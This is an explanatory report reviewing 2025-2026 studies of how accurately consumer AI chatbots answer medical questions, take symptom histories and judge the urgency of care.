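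The physicians called an answer problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified doctor would write, and unsafe if acting on part of it could harm the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.6% of its answers problematic and 5.0% unsafe. Llama had the highest share of problematic answers, at 43.2%, and 13.1% of its answers were unsafe. GPT-4o, from the company with the most users, had the highest share of unsafe answers, at 13.5%.

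When asked how to tell whether something is heartburn, GPT-4o described features of the pain that supposedly make a heart problem unlikely, which could lead a reader to ignore a heart attack. When asked about a constipated child, it suggested water or diluted juice without asking the child's age, although infants under six months should not have water. The most common fault was failing to ask questions. All four chatbots failed on "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?", which seems hard to answer safely without knowing how far along the pregnancy is.

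The four chatbots mostly failed on different questions, though. All four failed on only nine of the 222 questions, and all four gave acceptable answers to 80. A second opinion from another company's chatbot might therefore catch many errors. Similarly, the NOHARM study found that having one AI revise another's advice worked better than having a model review its own. But when two chatbots confidently disagreed, a person at home would still have to decide which one to believe.

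The unsafe rate has weaknesses. One physician rated each question, so one person's strictness can affect the figures. No doctors answered the same questions, so the 5% cannot be compared with a human rate. Draelos and her colleagues expect that doctors would do far better, since they know their patients and can examine them, but did not test this. They also apply the 5% to the 43 million Americans who ask chatbots medical questions each month, which gives over 2 million unsafe answers. This assumes everyone asks for advice, but many people only want a term or test result explained.

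In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues found worse results from the same period. Thirty-four students and staff at an American university wrote their own health prompts for four LLMs, and nine physicians rated the 212 answers. They judged 76% valid and only 67% free of notable harm. But the study was a competition with a $1,000 prize for the person whose entries received the highest harm ratings. Some entrants were presumably trying to make the models fail, so the harm figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. For GPT-4o, 81% of answers were free of notable harm, but there were only 26 of them.

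All of these models are now old. By mid-2026, ChatGPT's free users had GPT-5.5 Instant, about two generations after the GPT-4o that Draelos's team tested. The nearest newer test on real patients' questions is the second half of Afolabi's study, in which ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions. Five physicians rated the answers and flagged an invented fact in 0.7% of their ratings for Claude and in none for the other two. That is encouraging, but posts to a doctors' forum tend to be longer and more informative than search queries, and invented facts were only a small part of what Draelos's physicians objected to.

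*IatroBench* (2026) measures omissions, which were the larger danger in NOHARM. It scores the potential harm from a model's omissions on a scale of 0 to 4, across 60 scenarios. In its ten "golden hour" scenarios, named for the period when emergency treatment does most good, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7, Claude Opus 0.5 and Llama 4 2.3. In nine scenarios on harm reduction, which means making a dangerous activity less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and scored the maximum of 4 in one. In seven scenarios it gave no response.

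Newer models seem better, but unevenly, and a chatbot with a good average score can still leave out what a person most needs to know on a particular subject. Running Draelos's 222 questions through the current free chatbots would show how much has changed, and it would not be expensive.

### Photographs

Consumer chatbots now accept photos, which removes some of the difficulty of describing a mole in words. But in a Northwestern study of November 2026, reported in Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026), none of ten skin-cancer photo apps met accuracy benchmarks. Missing a melanoma is dangerous because a reassured user may not show the mole to anyone else for a year. These apps are built for a single task, so the result doesn't carry over directly to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it gives no reason for confidence in them either.

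High scores on medical image tests also deserve some suspicion. *First, do NOHARM* cites earlier work in which models scored well on imaging benchmarks and illustrated exam questions without access to the pictures, because the accompanying text contained enough clues. Models may also confidently describe images they were never given. A person who uploads a photo of a mole and types "is this bad?" supplies no such clues, so a benchmark of captioned images may greatly overstate how well the AI can interpret the photo.

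### Whether readers can tell a good answer from a bad one

A wrong answer does less damage if the reader notices it. Afolabi and colleagues showed ten laypeople and the five physicians the answers to the 30 forum posts, without saying which model wrote each one. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and judgement of urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and saw little difference between them.

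The laypeople and the physicians were answering different questions. The laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand, how far they could act on them and how much they trusted them, but were not asked to look for errors. There were only ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, and all had a degree or were studying for one. Claude's answers also had a length limit that the other models' did not, which may have lowered the physicians' scores for completeness. The study is too small to settle much, but its sample probably overstates the public's ability to spot medical errors, since older and less educated readers are unlikely to be better at this.

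Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. For Gemini, laypeople trusted the more accurate answers more, so lay judgement has some value. Still, a company that tunes a chatbot to please its users could make it easier to read but medically worse, and few users would notice. Free users would also be unlikely to notice that subscribers get a better model. Omissions are the hardest errors to see, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Even the 101 physicians in the NOHARM experiment passed over good advice on their screens.

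A patient may learn little about whether a diagnosis is right by reading the AI's explanation, even if it seems sensible. In another part of the study, Afolabi's team asked each model to give its reasoning on the exam questions, then blanked out the parts of the question it had cited, one at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is partly because exam questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so the others remain when one is removed. But blanking out a stated reason corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which is odd if those reasons were producing the answers.

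## Diagnosis when patients describe their own symptoms

A patient who consults a chatbot has to give it the information it needs to make a diagnosis. The patient may leave out an important symptom, or may settle on a different condition even when the AI names the right one. Researchers at the University of Oxford measured both problems in one experiment. Two Google studies, also from 2026, tested chatbots that interview patients, which ought to make them less likely to leave out important symptoms.

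### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as though they had fallen ill at home. Each scenario described the symptoms in everyday language, then the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including details irrelevant to the illness. The ten conditions ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants chose a level of care and named every medical condition they thought relevant.

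Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers merged the four lists. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it appeared on the merged list, even if the answer also included wrong guesses.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could chat with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. The team collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

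The team also gave each model the complete scenarios directly, without a participant, to measure its accuracy alone. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI names one when it has the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| AI mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final response | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

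With GPT-4o, about 29 of every 100 attempts failed because the AI never mentioned a relevant condition that it could have identified from the full scenario. At least another 31 failed after the AI had mentioned one. Llama 3 did best alone, with nearly perfect results on the full scenarios, but had no advantage with users. Command R+ was the weakest alone but had the highest figure in conversation, though the margins of error overlap.

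The control group, which had no LLM, did better than all three LLM groups, with 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so the control group's success rate was less than 1.76 times higher. For example, if a third of the people with an LLM named a relevant condition, their odds were 1 to 2, and about 47% of the control group named one. The control group also named more of the conditions that the doctors had marked as serious. The LLM groups did about as well as the control group only in choosing a level of care.

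The scoring explains part of the gap between the AI alone and the people who used it, because it favoured long lists of conditions and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the same rules applied to the control group, so list length can't explain why people did worse with an LLM than with a search engine. One possible reason is that an NHS web page describes a single condition in plain language, and readers can check each symptom against it.

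### What people left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see where information was lost. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the AI needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the AI asked, but in the other nine the participant never did.

Patients often don't know which details matter. Someone who is short of breath may not think to mention a long flight the week before, but a doctor would ask about recent travel because sitting for hours raises the risk of a clot. Several participants also narrowed the conversation with yes-or-no questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" An AI that answers exactly what it was asked will then talk about stress. One participant deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the AI's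 suggestions. This is a sensible way to check a human adviser, but it gives an AI less information to work with.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the AI started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another case, the AI gave a British participant an incomplete American phone number and advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

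Small differences in wording could also change the answer completely. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain sent very similar messages, but the AI told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Because the messages were so similar, describing the symptoms more carefully would not have protected the first person.

### Why people did not pick the right suggestion

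The AI suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the AI's suggestions at random.

Choosing between candidate diagnoses is a large part of what doctors train for. A person who reads that their headache might be a migraine, a tension headache or a bleed still has to work out which one fits. Some people relied on the AI's tone instead, and one explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

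Other participants did better. Some noticed that the conversation had gone wrong and steered it back, so people without medical training can sometimes correct the AI, but there are too few transcripts to show how often this happens.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also tried the two usual ways of testing models before release without recruiting a thousand people. They used the same models and conditions, and neither method would have revealed these failures.

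The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the ten conditions. For every model and scenario, the AI's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In several cases the AI scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition. The exam scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios users would do badly on, because exam questions already include the findings.

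The other shortcut was to simulate the patient with an LLM. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge who uses lay language, and had it consult each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people.

The test with simulated patients was too optimistic, and it also failed to show which cases were hard, which would still have made it useful. Across scenarios, simulated users' performance was unrelated to real users' performance in naming conditions and only weakly related in choosing the level of care. The simulated patients also behaved almost identically to one another. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

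The simulated patient has read the whole scenario, can pass on any part of it accurately, and reads the whole reply. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge presumably doesn't remove that knowledge, so it may still describe the symptoms a doctor would want to hear about. And because the same model played every patient, the test had none of the variety of 1,298 people, some of whom asked about stress or deliberately hid a symptom. Developers widely use simulated patients because they are cheap, but these results are a good reason to treat the developers' safety claims with caution until real people have tried the product.

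### How far the Oxford result carries

The participants pretended to have symptoms described in written scenarios, and their £2.25 payment did not depend on getting the right answer. This could bias the result in either direction. A person with a real headache can answer questions about it that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a strong reason to keep asking. But they may also be frightened, in pain or embarrassed, and nobody has written out their symptoms and medical history for them. Bean and colleagues chose scenarios as a first step because this put nobody at risk. They also picked common conditions, which many people might recognise without help, so an LLM could have more to offer someone with a rare disease.

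The models are a more obvious weakness, since all three date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before it answers. Bean and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on performance, and they think newer or specialised models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks. They are unsure whether people would benefit, or whether the gap between how the AI performs alone and how it performs with a user would grow.

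A better model could plausibly help with some of these failures. For example, it should more often give the same advice to two people who send almost the same message. But GPT-4o already found a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge was not what held its users back. Better knowledge alone could raise that figure by five points at most, whereas 60 points were lost when people used the model.

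The Oxford chatbots also had no instructions to interview anyone. Like general chatbots, they only replied to messages. A doctor leads the conversation because the patient can't be expected to know what is relevant, so the obvious next experiment was to have the AI lead it too.

### SymptomAI and the AI-led interview

In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google ran that experiment on people with symptoms of their own. They built a research chatbot on the company's Gemini model and put it in the app for Fitbit activity trackers. From June 2025 to April 2026, 40,000 American users enrolled and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, or arms, which differed in their instructions.

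| Arm | How the AI ran the conversation |
|---|---|
| User-led | Stayed on health topics and listed possible diagnoses, with no instruction to ask questions |
| Fixed questions | Asked a set list in up to six turns: where, when, how bad, what makes it better or worse, and so on |
| Flexible questions | Sought the same information in its own words and skipped what did not apply |
| Open interview with running list | Chose its own questions and gave an updated list of diagnoses at every turn |
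| Open interview with final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

All four AI-led interviews had higher top-5 accuracy than the user-led conversation, by an average of 27.57%. The two interviews with standard medical questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two open interviews, a difference small enough to be chance. The user-led conversation scored a little under 60% if the 27.57% is a relative gain, or a little under 50% if it means percentage points.

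The fixed list of questions, which medical students learn, worked about as well as letting the AI decide what to ask. Evidently, asking questions matters much more than which ones the AI asks. A company could get much of the improvement by adding a few paragraphs of instructions to a model it already has. The gain did not depend on the most powerful AI available, since the user-led arm used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model.

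Breda and colleagues cite older clinical studies in which the patient's history alone, without an examination, was the basis for 75% to 80% of diagnoses. Chest pain is an exception, and an average across everyday complaints will hide exceptions like it.

### Checking a diagnosis that patients report themselves

The SymptomAI study had no confirmed diagnoses on file for its participants, so the researchers asked them at the end of the chat what a doctor, nurse or other healthcare provider had told them. Participants who had not yet seen a provider about their symptoms got a reminder two weeks later. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (about 9%) ended up with a usable diagnosis.

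People misremember or simplify their diagnoses, and the provider may have been wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error. They removed replies such as "yes, I was diagnosed", and clinicians checked whether the reported conditions were plausible, but nobody looked at medical records. These errors would mostly make the AI look worse than it is, because a correct list of diagnoses can't match a wrong reported diagnosis.

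Another weakness is that some participants already had their diagnosis when they started chatting, and some had lived with a chronic illness for years. This probably makes the AI look more accurate than it is, because people who know they have gout tend to describe it the way their doctor does. Free diagnosis is supposed to help people who have a swollen toe and don't know why, and their cases are harder.

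The 9% are also people who saw a provider. The researchers tried to predict who would report a diagnosis from demographic details and type of illness and mostly failed, which is somewhat reassuring. But the Fitbit profiles did not record income, education or insurance. The study can't show how well the AI did for people who never reached a clinic, because they had no clinical diagnosis to check it against.

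Random assignment makes the five arms comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people drop out, and about two-thirds of those who enrolled never completed a conversation. If a long interview drove away impatient people who type very little, the interview arms would have kept the better informants, and the benefit of interviewing would be overstated. On the other hand, the researchers excluded conversations of fewer than ten words and ones with too little information for any diagnosis. The user-led arm presumably had more of these, so excluding them would have made that arm look better than it was. The advantage of interviewing is large and appeared in all four interview arms, so it would be surprising if dropout explained it all, but its exact size is uncertain.

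To check whether the results held outside the Fitbit population, which was about two-thirds female, Google surveyed 1,509 people from a commercial panel who had recently received a diagnosis and converted their answers into chat format. The AI included the right condition in its top five for 72.6% of them, compared with 77.7% of the Fitbit participants. The survey is a fair test of how well the AI can list possible conditions from patients' own words, but not of how well it can interview patients, because the respondents answered a structured questionnaire after their diagnosis and never chatted with the AI.

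### Doctors who read the same transcripts

Breda and colleagues then compared the AI with three family doctors on 517 of the conversations. For each one, two of the doctors read the transcript with the AI's diagnoses blanked out, and each listed five conditions without using a search engine or an AI. The third doctor ranked all three lists, which were in a random order and a uniform format, before seeing the diagnosis that the participant had reported. That doctor then marked where the diagnosis appeared on each list, if at all.

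The third doctor ranked the AI's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The AI's lists also contained the reported diagnosis more often, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This ratio is based only on cases in which exactly one list contained the reported diagnosis. That list was the AI's about 72% of the time and the doctor's about 28%, and 72 divided by 28 is roughly 2.56. The ratio therefore does not mean that the AI was right 2.56 times as often as the doctors across all cases.

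The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions, follow up on the answers or look at the patient, as they would in a clinic. They read a conversation in which the AI had chosen the questions, possibly to settle doubts that the doctor did not share. Breda and colleagues think this had a subtle effect on the result, and point out that the AI was still ahead on the transcripts that doctors considered complete. But a transcript can be complete enough for a plausible list of diagnoses and still lack the question that a particular doctor would have asked next. The study shows that the AI is better than doctors at listing diagnoses from an AI's interview, but not that it would beat a doctor who saw the patient.

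The AI outperformed the doctors mainly when the doctors were unsure. When they were confident in their own lists, the two did about equally well. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned how common each illness is, which would let it guess well from little evidence. Top-5 accuracy gives full credit for any list that includes the right diagnosis, and a list of the five most likely causes of a sore throat usually will. It is a weaker measure of how well rare and dangerous causes are diagnosed, because they add little to an average over everyday complaints.

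Fitbit data provide some evidence from outside the conversations. Among the 1,546 participants for whom the AI's first guess was a respiratory infection, measures such as heart rate at night changed in the days before they opened the chat. The tracker data are independent of what people typed, so these participants probably were ill. However, a much simpler tool that assigned an infection to everyone with a cough and fever might show the same pattern, and the readings can't establish that the AI distinguishes pneumonia from a cold.

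### The AMIE study in a Boston clinic

Google has also tested an interviewing AI on patients who were about to see a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, The Lancet, October 2026) describes a trial of AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Google Research, earlier tests had used simulated settings and patient actors.

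AMIE runs on Gemini and works through five phases. It asks about the main complaint, then about the symptoms and medical history, and checks its provisional diagnoses with further questions. It then summarises the case so that the patient can correct it before it offers possible diagnoses and answers questions. It keeps a running record of the patient's information, the possible conditions and the details still missing. The researchers had tuned it with feedback from clinicians and with simulated patients.

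Between April and November 2025, 114 patients with an urgent care appointment signed up and started a chat with the AI, up to five days before the visit. A hundred finished it, and 98 of those saw the clinician as planned. The clinician received the transcript and a summary, including the AI's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three internists went through each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis.

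AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases, or 56%. The right condition was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. The researchers also counted a suggestion as a match if it was "very close, but not exact".

Of the 98 final diagnoses, 52 were a clinician's judgement with no confirming test. Many urgent care complaints clear up by themselves and nobody finds out what they were. The treating clinicians had usually read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so in some of these cases AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis it was scored against. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in the untested cases, which may be because of this influence or because those cases were easier. Its accuracy was still high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test.

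Eight internists also compared the AI's lists and management plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison had biases in both directions. The clinicians had examined the patient and could see the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only the chat, but the researchers shortened its lists to match the clinicians', which removed some of its suggestions. With 98 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

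AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers examined its internal confidence estimates after each turn and found that they rose as the conversation went on, whether or not the final list of diagnoses was right. Further questions improved the list in conversations that ended well, where the right diagnosis tended to appear early, but didn't help in those that ended badly.

### Safety with a doctor watching

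A doctor watched every AMIE conversation live on a shared screen and could end it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. No doctor ended one. This is good news, but zero events in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would affect a very large number of the hundreds of millions of people who use free chatbots.

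The doctors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. In one conversation, the doctor asked more about the symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the doctor corrected the AI when it said that an operation the patient had already had was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six chats. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a clinician later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing a possible cancer. Patients using a chatbot alone at home would have no doctor on hand to correct such an error or reassure them.

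The clinic's staff had already sent anyone who needed emergency care elsewhere, so the trial could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. The researchers also excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and they required participants to have a laptop or desktop computer, fluent English and an existing relationship with the practice. Two patients still turned out during the chat to have an excluded problem, because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason they had given for their appointment. Such people will regularly use a chatbot on the open internet, which can't send them back to a research coordinator.

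The trial also had no control group of patients who saw a clinician without talking to AMIE first. Google staff designed and ran it with the hospital, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication on Google's blog under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That claim rests on what patients and clinicians told the researchers. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 75% of 44 visits, and several said patients arrived better prepared. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of this came from the AI and how much from patients having just spent time thinking about their symptoms with a doctor looking on.

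The research paper's conclusion is more modest than the headline. Hits Radio quotes it as saying that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told the station that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without that level of supervision. Both statements seem right, and they apply to free chatbots, which patients use without supervision.

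### What interviewing would change in a free chatbot

The SymptomAI trial, in people with real symptoms, is good evidence that an AI gives a better list of diagnoses when it asks questions first. Asking questions deals with incomplete first messages, which were a large part of what went wrong in the Oxford study. But neither Google study measured what patients believed after reading the list. Breda's team scored the list itself, and the Boston patients had a clinician to sort out the diagnosis within a few days.

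The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much a good interview would help. In the experiment, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants named one, a ratio of about 53%. Suppose an interview recovered all the information lost when users described their own symptoms, so that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations. At the same ratio, about half of users would name one, roughly the same share as in the control group, which used a search engine. The calculation is crude, since some participants will have thought of the right condition without help, but it suggests that good questions would bring a chatbot level with a web search, and that doing better would also require changing how the answer reaches the user.

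Longer lists of possible conditions could make it harder for patients to pick the right one. The Oxford participants chose badly from about two suggestions, while SymptomAI gives up to five and AMIE gave seven or more. Each extra condition can raise a top-5 or top-7 score, but it also gives the reader more to sort through. A clinician can use a list of seven as a reminder of what to rule out, but a layperson would probably find one condition with a clear reason and next step more useful, even though it would score lower in these studies.

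People may also be unwilling to sit through an interview. In KFF's poll, many of those who used AI for health wanted a quick answer, and answering questions about when the pain began and what makes it worse takes longer than getting an immediate reply. A company whose users can leave for a rival has a reason to answer before asking questions, and each additional turn costs a free service money. But AMIE's patients liked being asked questions, and many told interviewers that they felt understood, though they had volunteered for a study that paid them $25 or $50.

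Breda and colleagues and OpenAI differ on how much current chatbots interview their users. Breda and colleagues write that all the major consumer LLMs still let the user lead the conversation, while OpenAI says that its newer models are better at asking for context. Both could be true, because a model can ask one follow-up question and still answer before it has taken a full history. SymptomAI is a research prototype that Google says is not for diagnostic use, and AMIE's code and prompts are not public. Users can ask a free chatbot to question them before it suggests anything. The SymptomAI results make this reasonable to try, but the people who most need the interview are the least likely to know to ask for one.

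## Judging how urgently someone needs care

For someone deciding at home what to do next, good triage may matter more than a good list of diagnoses. Undertriage can lead to a death, while overtriage mostly wastes money and time, though it can also harm other patients. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites reviews that link crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. It also cites research on alarm fatigue, in which hospital staff stop responding to alarms because too many are false. People would presumably learn to ignore a chatbot that kept sending them to hospital unnecessarily.

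A tool can easily miss fewer emergencies by sending more people to emergency care unnecessarily, or the reverse. If it advised an ambulance for every headache, it would never miss a bleed around the brain in someone who reported one. A single accuracy score doesn't show this trade-off, so readers need to consider both error rates together.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Two days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its triage. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as lab results and vital signs, for a total of 60 vignettes.

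Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to assign each vignette to one of four levels of care. Half of the vignettes had only one right level, and the other half were edge cases where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable.

The researchers then made 16 versions of every vignette, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative commented on how serious the problem was, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport. This produced 960 responses, each from a new chat. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one right answer.

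| Right level of care | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health undertriaged patients in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It overtriaged people who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%). Most of these responses advised a scheduled appointment, which was one level too high, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. Race and sex made no significant difference, though the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

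ChatGPT Health overtriaged 95.3% of the people who could have stayed at home when it had only their symptoms, and 34.4% when it also had objective findings such as test results. For a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat, all 16 responses correctly advised staying at home when the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test result, 13 of 16 advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

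The physicians answered "stay at home" in both versions, but advising someone to get a strep test they have not had is not a serious mistake. The 64.8% therefore probably includes some sensible caution. People at home seldom have lab results, though, so the 95.3% is closer to what they would experience.

### The four vignettes behind the emergency figure

The 51.6% figure comes from only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. Each condition was presented with and without test results, and each vignette had 16 variants. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies.

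The asthma patient was 36 and still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down because the findings did not prove respiratory failure. Ramaswamy says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* that the tool struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the difficult cases had an "element of time", meaning the AI had to judge how long the patient could safely wait.

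The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). None of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses understated the urgency. Adding these to the original 64 would cut the rate of missed emergencies from about half to about one in six. The lower figure would be no more trustworthy, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

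In the *Peer Review File* that Nature Medicine published with the study, one reviewer concluded that the AI handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The same reviewer pointed out that the variations mostly did not affect the output, so the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times. For example, the sixteen asthma messages were nearly identical, which makes them closer to one test than to sixteen.

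Another reviewer argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than to consult ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is free at all hours, does not screen out emergencies, and has so many users that even rare failures could cause harm. This argument against the study is most convincing for a stroke, which the AI recognised anyway. Someone who can't tell whether their asthma is bad enough to need hospital care is much more likely to ask a chatbot, and the AI usually got that case wrong.

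OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's test was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in the real world.

### The Macquarie reply

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested a version of OpenAI's objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). They asked how much of the error rate came from the instructions in the Mount Sinai prompt. The prompt told the AI to use only the information in the message, to choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first, and to state its confidence as a percentage.

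The first experiment used 17 new scenarios that LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. Five leading models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions, and 70.1% of the time when the messages sounded like a patient's and the models could answer freely. The researchers then changed only the answer format for one asthma case, running each model 25 times per format.

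| Model | Correct when it had to give a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for the same patient 0% of the time when it could answer only with a letter and 100% of the time when it could use its own words. A letter-only test would have shown a dangerous failure that did not occur in the model's free-text answers.

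But this was a single case, and not one of Mount Sinai's. In a second experiment, the Macquarie team tested six leading models on the 60 original vignettes, using only the basic variant of each, in which the patient is a white man, no friend comments and he has no obstacle to care. A physician checked that the versions in patients' language kept the same facts and urgency. The next table shows how often the models undertriaged the four emergency vignettes.

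| Message | Form of answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Mount Sinai prompt | Letter | 16.7% |
| Mount Sinai wording without the exam instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's language | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's language | Letter | 20.8% |

Free text did worse this time, the opposite of the first experiment's result, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped an earlier claim that natural conversation fixes the models' triage.

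The 50% is based on letter grades, which people using a chatbot at home don't see. Two LLMs converted each free-text answer into a letter, and every miss was a "C", for care within 24 to 48 hours. The answers themselves were more urgent. For DKA without test results, the models typically said it looked like DKA and told patients to check blood sugar and ketones at once and be seen the same day. They told patients to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so same-day advice counted as a miss.

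Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. In a real chat, the patient could reply with a blood sugar reading, for example, and the AI could revise its advice, but the experiment ended after one message.

### Why neither side can claim the result

The Macquarie results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers could not test it because it was not available in their region. They tested strong general models, whereas ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini when Mount Sinai tested it. They also looked up its answers to the same four basic variants and found one miss in four. That figure understates how often it missed, because ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department in only one of the 16 variants, which happened to be the basic one.

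The six models also did badly on that patient in every format. They recommended the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the exact prompt and in none of the 12 free-text runs with a patient's wording. Advice such as "go now if your ketones are high" protects only people who can measure their ketones and who act on the result. In the Oxford experiment, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than those without one.

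However, the 51.6% is not a reliable rate of missed emergencies, because the share missed on the same four vignettes ranged from 17% to 50% depending only on the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how it was scored, since each format produced new answers.

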